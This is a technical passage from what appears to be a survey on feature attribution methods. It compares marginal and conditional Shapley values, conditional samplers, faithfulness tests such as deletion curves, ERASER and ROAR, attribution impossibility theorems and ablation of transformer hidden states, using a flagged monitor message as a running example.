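Rozenfeld extends the causal argument to explain why an unused feature receives credit. He shows that with two correlated features, conditional Shapley values are the average of two causal accounts, one in which $x_1$ influences $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ influences $x_1$. Since neither feature influences the other in the program, he concludes that the conditional approach wrongly treats correlation as causation.

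Both sides also argue from rules about what an attribution should never do. Janzing and colleagues hold that an input the function ignores should score zero. Conditional Shapley values break this rule on real data too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received a substantial conditional Shapley value because it correlates with the inputs.

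In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue instead that two models should receive the same attributions if their outputs match everywhere on the data manifold, the region where natural data lie. If one feature can be worked out from the others, an engineer can rewrite a model so that it computes the feature instead of reading it. The model's decisions stay the same, but the feature's marginal attribution drops to zero. To test this, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one in 98.5% of cases. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, while the conditional value remained similar.

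The zero, which they treat as an error that hides a bias, correctly describes the second network, since the fine-tuning largely removed the network's response to that entry. But it doesn't show that the network treats men and women alike, because other entries can carry the same information. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore has good reason to want the conditional value, while an engineer deciding which input to remove needs the marginal one.

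The same paper also shows that if a model is so accurate that its output equals the true probability of the label, its conditional average given the kept features is the probability of the label given those features, which does not depend on the model. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, where a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and computed how much each answer improved accuracy. The conditional Shapley values of the original forest agreed with these figures. They consider this a strength, but it is a limitation for faithfulness, because two perfectly accurate models receive the same conditional attributions even if they rely on different redundant inputs.

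The strongest objection to marginal sampling is that it can create unrealistic inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs. Shuffling either column creates records of pregnant men. The training data contain none, so the model's output for these records depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance, the increase in a model's error after shuffling one feature's column, on simulated data with ten features and known coefficients. Five features had a coefficient of 1. Two of these had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the other three were independent. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and frequently above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regressions produced the right order, as did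 all three kinds of model when the correlation was zero.

In a simpler simulation, the target depended only on $x_1$, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ were strongly correlated. The forest's predictions also varied with $x_2$ in regions with no data, where permutation places many of its test points. Hooker and Mentch judge permutation scores by the rule that generated the data. A high score for $x_2$ is misleading by that standard, but it correctly describes how the forest responds to $x_2$ in those regions. It provides very little information about how the forest handles ordinary inputs.

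Frye and colleagues found that marginal Shapley values often failed to explain outliers in generated records of 20 readings. The readings in a normal record are all near 0 or all near 1, while an outlier has its first five near the opposite value from the rest. A tree-based detector classified every record correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five readings had the five highest scores. Marginal values failed in a quarter of cases with the least noise and two-thirds with the most, while conditional values failed far less often. They attribute the failures to uncontrolled behaviour of the detector outside the data manifold. But marginal sampling can join half of an all-zero record to half of an all-one record, and the result really is an outlier, so the detector may be working properly. Marginal sampling still gives a poor explanation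 because it compares the outlier with a background full of artificial outliers.

The two camps still disagree about how serious extrapolation is. Rozenfeld regards it as a practical problem that analysts can often reduce, caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates poorly. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) consider unrestricted permutation flawed and propose replacements that limit how far the altered inputs stray from the data. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) also choose conditional averages, but they concede that marginal averages suit someone interested only in a model's algebraic dependencies. They prove that Shapley values cannot distinguish features that work together from features that repeat each other, so even a perfect conditional sampler would leave the copied feature ambiguous.

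Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose choosing between marginal and conditional Shapley values according to purpose, using marginal values to be "true to the model" and conditional values to be "true to the data". For the first purpose, they used a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. They set each applicant's features to their averages in the order of their Shapley values, and the predicted risk fell much faster in the marginal order than in the conditional order. This result was nearly certain in advance because the regression's log odds are linear, and for a linear function the marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its mean.

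For the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also gave credit to the ignored genes. Marginal values showed a similar benefit when the lasso was replaced with a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

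Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, object that conditional values reflect both the model and the data. They split each value into a direct part, from setting the feature, and a dependence part, from what the feature reveals about features not yet known. In the copied-feature example, the 1/4 for $x_1$ is entirely direct and the 1/4 for $x_2$ is entirely dependence. The split correctly identifies $x_1$ as the feature the function uses, but still gives it only half of its marginal score, because in one of the two orders $x_2$ comes first and receives the credit.

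Marginal scores are "true to the model" only in the sense that they describe the function the network computes over all inputs, including combinations of features that never occur. Conditional scores describe the network's outputs on natural inputs but can't show which of several related features produced them. A reviewer who wants to know which features a monitor uses should therefore start with marginal removal, then check whether the monitor's response to the altered messages is meaningful.

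### How conditional samplers work, and what their errors do

Conditional sampling needs the distribution of the removed part given the kept parts, but the data rarely contain enough matching examples to estimate it directly. The survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues gives the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Few records, if any, will match that height exactly, and when many features must match, the only matching record may be that of the person whose prediction is being explained.

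The simplest solution is to assume a joint normal distribution, as Zintgraf and colleagues did for patches of an image. If $R$ is the removed part and $K$ the kept part, the samples come from a normal distribution with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{R|K} = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}(x_K - \mu_K), \qquad \Sigma_{R|K} = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KR}$$

The first formula moves the mean towards the value that the kept part predicts, and the second reduces the spread. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the kept pixel has the value 2, then the samples for the other have mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. A normal distribution captures how strongly pixels vary together, but not sharp edges or the shape of an ear. The filled patch can still look unlike anything in a photograph, in which case the classifier has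 to extrapolate again.

Aas and colleagues offer two alternatives for tables of data. One converts each feature to a normal distribution, samples there and converts back, which preserves the shape of each feature's own distribution. The other takes replacement values from existing records and gives record $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D_i$ is the distance between the record's kept features and those of the case under study. A small $\sigma$ relies on a few close matches and gives noisy estimates. A large $\sigma$ includes records that don't match, and as it grows the method turns back into marginal sampling. Aas and colleagues found that it worked well when there were only a few kept features, and in their combined method they switched to normal distributions above three.

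In their simplest simulation, with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the conditional methods came closer than marginal sampling to the exact conditional Shapley values once the correlation exceeded 0.05. This shows that the conditional methods can approximate those values, but it gives Janzing and colleagues no reason to accept them as the right target.

More flexible samplers are neural networks. An inpainting model, for example, learns to fill holes in photographs and can supply replacement image patches. Frye and colleagues trained a generative model to fill in any subset of missing features. They also trained a surrogate, a second network that takes the kept features and directly predicts the original network's average output. In their survey, Chen, Covert and colleagues favour these two approaches and report that the surrogate is simpler to train and more accurate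 in practice. They also warn that these estimates are all hard to check, because the true conditional distribution is unknown except in artificial cases.

A sampler's errors pass straight into the score. If it draws from $q(v \mid x_K)$ when the true distribution is $p(v \mid x_K)$, the average is off by

$$\sum_v \big[q(v \mid x_K) - p(v \mid x_K)\big]\, f(v, x_K)$$

Taking more samples doesn't reduce this error. In the drug example, the true chance of "yes" given the other features is 95%, and the weight of evidence is 0.36 bits. A sampler that put the chance at 80% would give 1.17 bits, and one that put it at 99% would give 0.08 bits. A modest mistake about the messages changes the score severalfold, even though the classifier is the same. The error matters most when the sampler gives the wrong weights to values that the network responds to very differently.

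For text, the natural sampler is a language model. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, call their version OLM. They were concerned that deleting a word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. If a film-review classifier treats any ungrammatical text as negative, deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." lowers the positive score, but so might deleting almost any other word. In a negative review, similar deletions would change nothing. The attribution scores would then reflect the classifier's response to bad grammar.

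OLM hides a word, has the language model BERT propose replacements based on the rest of the sentence, and averages the classifier's output over them. The score of word $x_i$ for class $c$ is

$$r(x_i) = f_c(x) - \sum_{v} p_{\text{LM}}(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f_c(x_{\setminus i}, v)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the replacement. Harbecke and Alt drew 100 replacements per word. One of their examples is the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which the classifier correctly rated negative. The word "forced" scored highly under OLM but not under deletion, replacement with an "unknown" marker or gradient methods. Replacing it with "warm" or "beautiful" reduced the probability of "negative" to less than 0.001, while "cold" and "old" left it at about 1.

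The same example contains a sampling error. BERT's most frequent proposal, with 9 of the 100 draws, was "familiar", which gives "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending". A critic would be unlikely to write that, and the classifier rated it fully negative. Harbecke and Alt list the 16 most frequent replacements, which account for 43 draws. Over these draws, the probability of "negative" averages 0.55, so the score of "forced" would be about 0.45. Without the nine draws of "familiar", the average is 0.43 and the score about 0.57.

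Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that language models sometimes produce text that is ungrammatical or makes no sense for the task. They also expect the errors to grow when several words are missing at once, as Shapley values require. Even a perfect language model would not solve the problem of predictable words. In the flagged message about surgery, most plausible replacements for "blood thinners" are other medicines. OLM could therefore give the phrase a score near zero even if replacing it with "gym membership" would greatly change the monitor's output.

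Harbecke and Alt compared OLM with deletion on three tasks. The average correlation between the two sets of word scores was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammar makes sense, since deleting a word often creates the kind of error the classifier looks for, while BERT's replacements tend to avoid it. The choice of replacement therefore has a large effect on the scores, but the correlations don't establish which scores are more faithful. Harbecke and Alt note that the field has no general way to evaluate explanations.

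## How input attributions are tested for faithfulness

The correct attribution for a trained network is unknown, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They usually remove the parts of the input that an attribution ranks highest and check whether the output changes as much as the ranking implies.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two such tests for images in *RISE* (2018). In the deletion test, an analyst removes features one after another, highest attribution first, and records the output after each removal. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input with the top $k$ of its $d$ features removed, the area under the curve is

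$$A = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

A small area is a good result because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is good in that test.

Suppose the reviewer of the flagged message removes four phrases from "Can I stop my blood thinners before the surgery on Friday?" and the monitor gives these scores:

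| Order of removal | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood thinners, surgery, stop, on Friday | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| stop, surgery, blood thinners, on Friday | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| on Friday, stop, surgery, blood thinners | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

If removing "surgery" alone lowers the score by 0.07, the second row is the occlusion ranking, since removing each of the other phrases alone lowers it by 0.10 ("stop"), 0.05 ("blood thinners") and 0.01 ("on Friday"). The monitor's score stays high as long as either "surgery" or "blood thinners" remains. The order in the first row removes them together and gets the smallest area under the deletion curve. The deletion curve can reveal redundancy that removing each phrase alone misses, because its removals accumulate.

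*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion gives better scores to attribution maps that mark a few important regions sharply, while insertion, which starts from a black image, gives better scores to maps that also spread over secondary regions. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its early steps stay close to the original image. Deletion is also the test on which the paper's own method did best.

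### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two simpler measures in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models. Both apply to a rationale $r$, a set of words that supposedly supports the prediction:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the text without the rationale, and $f(r)$ is the output for the rationale alone. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

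In the example, the words outside the four phrases are treated as fixed. The rationale "blood thinners, surgery" has a comprehensiveness of $0.93 - 0.30 = 0.63$ and a sufficiency of $0.93 - 0.82 = 0.11$. Occlusion's top two phrases, "stop" and "surgery", have a comprehensiveness of only 0.21. But if the monitor gives 0.87 to a message that keeps just those two, they have a better (lower) sufficiency of 0.06. The two metrics disagree because the medical phrases are redundant, so one is enough to keep the score up and both must be removed to bring it down.

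ERASER's datasets also include rationales that people marked. An attribution's agreement with these rationales measures its plausibility. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared plausibility with a faithfulness score for three language models and found correlations below 0.04 in absolute value.

Some newer tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, which uses the full range of scores and requires no cut-off. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this can make methods with higher scores look better merely because they keep more of the text. For example, a method that scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 keeps three of them on average, while a method with exactly half those scores keeps 1.5, even though the two differ only in scale. Huang and Chan correct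 this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected number of words. After the correction, no method was consistently best on their sufficiency measure.

### Tests that favour their own replacement

If a deletion test uses the same replacement as an occlusion attribution, removing the first feature lowers the output by exactly that feature's occlusion score. Occlusion ranks the feature with the largest score first, so no other ranking can produce a larger first drop. If the features' effects are additive, the drop after $k$ removals is the sum of the removed features' occlusion scores, and removing features in order from largest score to smallest maximises that sum for every $k$. Occlusion then gets the best possible result on the test, even if the replacement is poor.

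Take the function $f = 4(1 - x_1) + x_2$ at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, where the output is 5.

| Replacement | Occlusion score of $x_1$ | Occlusion score of $x_2$ | Outputs if $x_1$ goes first | Outputs if $x_2$ goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 5, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 1 |

Occlusion with 0 ranks $x_2$ first, and occlusion with 1 ranks $x_1$ first. Each scores better than the other on the deletion test that uses its own replacement. A good deletion result therefore can't justify a replacement that the attribution and the test share, and an analyst who wants independent evidence should test with a different one.

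The advantage is limited when features interact. In the flagged message, the occlusion order had the lower score after one removal but did much worse than the other order after two. An analyst can remove this weakness by searching for the order of removal that does best on the test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) includes such a search among the methods it compares. The search finds the most damaging order of removal, but a good result on the same test is then not evidence of anything else.

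### Lost evidence or damage

A classifier's output may fall after a deletion because the evidence is gone, or because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the second effect on ImageNet. Their network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had therefore survived in the remaining tenth of the pixels, but the original network couldn't use it.

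Such changes are more unfamiliar to some language models than to others. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, altered film-review sentences and counted how many the model then rated less probable than 99% of the originals. When they replaced the important words with an "unknown" marker, at least 97% of the sentences fell below this threshold for an instruction-tuned version of the language model Gemma-2b, compared with fewer than 2% for a version fine-tuned on the task. A deletion score from the instruction-tuned model is therefore much harder to interpret, although low probability is only one sign that an input is unfamiliar to a model.

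### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues responded with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, replaced the top fraction with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. A good attribution should produce a large fall in accuracy even though the new networks were trained on images with pixels replaced. As controls, they used random rankings and an edge-detection filter that doesn't depend on any network.

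The experiment tested 18 attribution methods on three image collections, with five networks trained on each of 540 modified datasets. Three gradient methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random rankings and often did worse, although all three had seemed to work when tested without retraining. Two other methods did far better than random. Both add noise to the image 15 times, then one combines the squares of the resulting gradients and the other takes their variance.

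The three basic methods did worse than random partly because of how the test handled the signs of their scores. Squaring the scores, which moves strongly negative pixels from the bottom of the ranking to the top, raised the methods slightly above random.

ROAR's larger weakness is that it measures the retrained networks rather than the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless or merely redundant. For the earlier function that depends on $x_1$ but not on its exact copy $x_2$, an attribution that ranks $x_1$ first is correct, but after $x_1$ is removed, a retrained model uses $x_2$ instead and is just as accurate. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly treats ROAR as better evidence about which features matter in the dataset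 than about which matter to a particular model.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar add that retraining leaks the correct label. If an analyst computes each training text's attribution for its correct label, that label influences where the gaps fall, and the new model can learn from the pattern of gaps. They favour recomputing the attribution after each round of removals, so that a redundant feature moves up the ranking once the feature that made it redundant is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the attribution maps are, so a method's rank can depend partly on that blurriness.

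### Training with masks

Another approach is to train the model on text with missing words before testing it. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase and colleagues did this for a fixed number of missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar extended it to any number. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words, on 16 classification tasks. They left half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the words. Ordinary training of such models masks only about 12% to 15%.

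To test an attribution, the researchers mask the words it ranks as most important in steps, recomputing the attribution after each step. The attribution passes if the model performs worse than it does under random masking. At each step, they also compare the model's internal activations with those from randomly masked validation texts, to detect inputs that still look unusual. They acknowledge that this check can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

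They compared nine attribution methods and found masking methods generally more faithful than gradient methods. They attribute this to the training, which makes masked inputs familiar. This is plausible, but the test also masks words, which gives masking methods the advantage described above. The comparison can't separate the two effects.

This approach tests a company's deployed model only if that model had the mask training. It can't certify an attribution for an ordinary model already released. The training also changes what a gap means. A model that learns to predict labels from whatever words remain will fill in predictable information, as conditional sampling does, so a word that is predictable from its context may appear unimportant.

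### Agreement and validity

Madsen later joined the Guide Labs team, whose two conditions for faithfulness, agreement and validity, make training part of the requirement. Madsen and colleagues state both conditions relative to a chosen family of interventions. With a tolerance $\xi$, agreement requires for each intervention that

$$|\widehat{\Delta f} - \Delta f| \leq \xi$$

where $\widehat{\Delta f}$ is the predicted change and $\Delta f$ the measured one. Validity requires training that included the altered states or explicitly regularised the model for them. For an edit to a concept inside the model, the new values must also stay within the observed range.

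An occlusion score automatically agrees with the effect of removing the input it scores, so agreement is a real test only when the family of interventions includes others. In the flagged message, the occlusion scores of "blood thinners" and "surgery" add up to 0.12, but removing both phrases lowers the monitor's score by 0.63. The sum therefore fails as a prediction of the joint effect at any tolerance below 0.51.

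Madsen and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods applied to ordinary models violate validity. That conclusion is fair for zeros and arbitrary masks, but too broad for replacements that produce normal text, since ordinary language models are trained on normal text. They also define validity only by how a model was trained, but training on masked inputs doesn't guarantee a sensible response to every mask, and a model without such training may still respond sensibly to some masks.

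### Fluent replacements

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave the classifier unchanged and make the altered text fluent. They hide the 10% of words that an attribution ranks highest, and a second language model, the editor, fills the gaps. They have trained the editor to choose words that change the classifier's prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, they hide another 10%, up to 50%. An attribution scores well if the editor can change the prediction by replacing few words.

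For the instruction-tuned Gemma, the two smaller editors produced improbable sentences in at most 2.6% of cases, and the largest in up to 10.9%. The fine-tuned Gemma gave these results with the smallest editor, over 200 texts per dataset:

| Attribution method | Film-review sentences: % of words hidden | News topics: % of words hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 42.9 |
| Zeroing one word at a time | 35.5 | 42.0 |
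| KernelSHAP, an estimate of Shapley values | 44.1 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.8 |
| Random ranking | 44.6 | 44.0 |

This is encouraging for occlusion, because its ranking clearly beat chance on film reviews even though zeroing a word is very different from rewriting it. The evidence for news topics is weak, since every method was close to random. Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because the implementation averaged only five gradients.

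The editor also limits the test because it adds evidence for the opposite answer as well as removing evidence for the current one. If it can turn "a film" into "terrible film", the classifier's answer may change even though "a" contributed nothing to it. The test therefore finds positions where a rewrite has a strong effect, and these might differ with another editor. The 50% cap also compresses the averages, because a text whose answer never changes counts as 50%.

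### Matched random baselines

Basu and Chakraborty also leave the model unchanged, and compare each rationale with random sets of the same number of words. They measure how much of the prediction survives when only the rationale remains:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the score for the full text, $s(r)$ the score when only the rationale is left and $s(\emptyset)$ the score for an empty text. In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. The words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone give 0.72, and an empty text gives 0.50, so retention is $0.22/0.28 = 0.79$. They repeat the measurement with 50 random sets of words. If the rationale beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

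This single-sentence result is weak evidence of faithfulness, though they describe it as strong faithfulness. Their $p$-value is the number of random sets that do at least as well, plus one, divided by 51, which gives $5/51$, or about 0.10. Their win rates are more reliable because they are based on 500 texts per dataset.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, using attributions from attention weights and from gradients. They either deleted the words outside the rationale or replaced them with text from other examples. This choice could change the win rate, so a faithfulness score is incomplete unless it is reported with the method used. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention scores for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion but 42.6% under replacement, while the figures for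 Qwen were 77.3% and 77.5%. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. Llama 3.2, for example, scored 71.3% under deletion and 91.8% under replacement.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution had win rates below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call anti-faithful. Only two were below 40%, and several were so close to 50% that "no better than chance" would be a safer description.

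Random baselines remove the effect of damage only if all sets of the same size cause equal damage. This is unlikely in text, where keeping two adjectives may produce a more natural fragment than keeping "a" and a comma. Replacement text can also introduce new evidence. Basu and Chakraborty filter out words that reveal the label, but acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

### Planted answers

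Researchers can also test an attribution method in a case where they know what the model should rely on. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar describe how Arras and colleagues used an entirely synthetic task with a known explanation, while Bastings and colleagues added artificial correlations to real datasets and checked whether attributions identified them. For the monitor, an engineer could add a nonsense word to every high-stakes training message, train the probe and check whether the attribution ranks that word first. Bastings and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so a method that finds the nonsense word may still give unfaithful attributions for the monitor in use.

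The engineer must also check that the model really uses the planted cue, because planting it only determines what the data contain. An experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR shows why this matters. They generated examples with 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so four features carry information about the label. Removing the other 12 features first, as the worst possible ranking would, quickly reduced the accuracy of the original linear model, while retrained models lost no accuracy until removal reached the four informative features.

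The fall in accuracy correctly reflected the original model's dependence on the 12 uninformative features, though Hooker and colleagues take this result as a failure of testing without retraining. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, so a least-squares model can use those 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. It will generally give them weight for this reason, and removing them disrupts the noise correction. The ranking was still wrong about which features carry information about the label.

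### Whether the impossibility theorems cover occlusion

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on what attribution methods can do if they are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Occlusion is linear but not complete, since its scores in the study-room example add up to 9 when the output changes by 5, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.

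Sarpong and Commey describe Bilodeau and colleagues' result too broadly when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature.

Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves slightly from its actual value, for instance whether it rises or falls. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, any decision rule based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

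$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case, which random guessing also achieves. The reason is that the attribution depends on what the model does at the baseline, and a flexible model can behave one way near the actual input and any other way further off.

The same reasoning applies to occlusion. Two models that use a single feature can respond in opposite ways near its actual value, with one output rising and the other falling as the feature increases. Beyond that neighbourhood, each output can follow a straight line to any value at the replacement point, so both outputs can change by the same amount when the feature is replaced. The models then receive identical occlusion scores. Occlusion therefore can't show how a model responds to small changes, though it correctly measures the effect of the full replacement.

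Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, while gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. They didn't test occlusion, and they write that there is still no theory of when perturbation methods are reliable.

Two other impossibility results concern related features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that adding up one score per feature fails as an attribution method even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. Likewise, in the flagged message, only a joint score for "blood thinners" and "surgery" would have predicted the drop. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete across equally good models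 that use those features differently. An analyst can still measure what one removal does to one model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which change matters and then running the model on many examples of it. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of the models whose output moves by more than 1% when the features change by 5%, provided the output never changes faster than the input. The reviewer of the flagged message would need far fewer runs, since a few dozen realistic rewordings would show directly which ones bring the monitor's score below 0.80.

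## Removing part of a transformer's hidden state

Removal works on hidden states as well as on inputs. The reviewer of the flagged message could leave the text alone and remove one unit, one direction or the whole hidden state at the word "surgery". Choosing a replacement is harder for a hidden state than for a word, because people can judge whether a reworded sentence looks normal but can't tell by looking at 4,096 numbers whether the model would ever produce them.

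### The formula for a hidden unit

Zintgraf and colleagues extended prediction difference from pixels to hidden units. Let $h$ be the vector of values in one layer and $z(h)$ the value of a later node, such as a class score. If unit $i$ is unobserved and the other units $h_{\setminus i}$ keep their values, the expected value of the later node is

$$g(z \mid h_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{h_i} p(h_i \mid h_{\setminus i})\; z(h_{\setminus i}, h_i)$$

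For units with continuous values the sum becomes an integral. The unit's score is the activation difference

$$\text{AD}_i(z \mid h) = z(h) - g(z \mid h_{\setminus i})$$

This is a plain difference because $z$ need not be a probability, in which case the weight of evidence doesn't apply.

The formula requires conditional sampling, although the 2017 paper introduces it as the counterpart of the marginal approximation. In the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues call it the counterpart of the conditional formula, and that description matches the equation.

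The experiments in the 2017 paper removed patches of the image, not hidden units. They treated units inside GoogLeNet as the output $z$, measured how those units responded, and averaged the results over each feature map. One map in the middle of the network responded mostly to the eyes of animals, and another mostly to the background. The results therefore show what activates a unit, but not how the unit affects the prediction. The paper doesn't explain how to sample $h_i$ and gives no evidence that the formula works on hidden units.

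### Five kinds of ablation

Language model researchers usually call removal "ablation". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares several kinds, which differ in what they replace $a(x)$ with, where $a(x)$ is the value of the removed part on prompt $x$.

| Ablation | Replacement for $a(x)$ | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Fixed value |
| Mean | The average of $a$ over a set of prompts | Fixed value |
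| Resample | $a(x')$, where $x'$ is another prompt drawn at random | Marginal sample |
| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an edited version of the same prompt | Depends on the prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's predictions least, on average over a set of prompts | Fixed value, found by training |

None of the five methods draws its replacement value from $p(h_i \mid h_{\setminus i})$. Counterfactual ablation comes closest because the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original. Li and Janson use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". The edited prompt replaces Mary and John with random names. The replacement value therefore fits the sentence pattern, but it may not fit the other hidden units, which still reflect the original names.

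Zero ablation of an attention head or a feed-forward block is the same as deleting the component, because these components add their outputs to the residual stream (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). Mean ablation replaces the component's output with a constant bias. Zeroing a whole hidden state is more drastic. If the reviewer zeroes the state at "surgery" after layer 10, this deletes the token's embedding and everything that ten layers have added to it.

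Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a prediction. Deletion removes information that the later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. If the reviewer replaces the state at "surgery" with the state at "dinner" from another message, the model loses the information about surgery and also receives false evidence of a dinner.

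### A layer with two units

A small example shows how much the conditional formula can differ from the usual ablations. Suppose a layer has two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Over natural prompts they are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The state on the current prompt is $(2, 2)$. The readout is $f(h) = h_1$, which does not depend on $h_2$.

| What replaces $h_1$ | Average output afterwards | Attribution of $h_1$ |
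|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| The mean | 0 | 2 |
| Values from random prompts, averaged | 0 | 2 |
| Values drawn given $h_2 = 2$, averaged | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The last row uses the formula for a conditional normal distribution. Given $h_2 = 2$, the mean of $h_1$ is $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$ and its variance is $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$. The mean is the constant that minimizes squared error, so optimal ablation also gives 2. The attribution from counterfactual ablation depends on the edited prompt. For example, if $h_1$ is 1.5 on that prompt, the attribution is 0.5.

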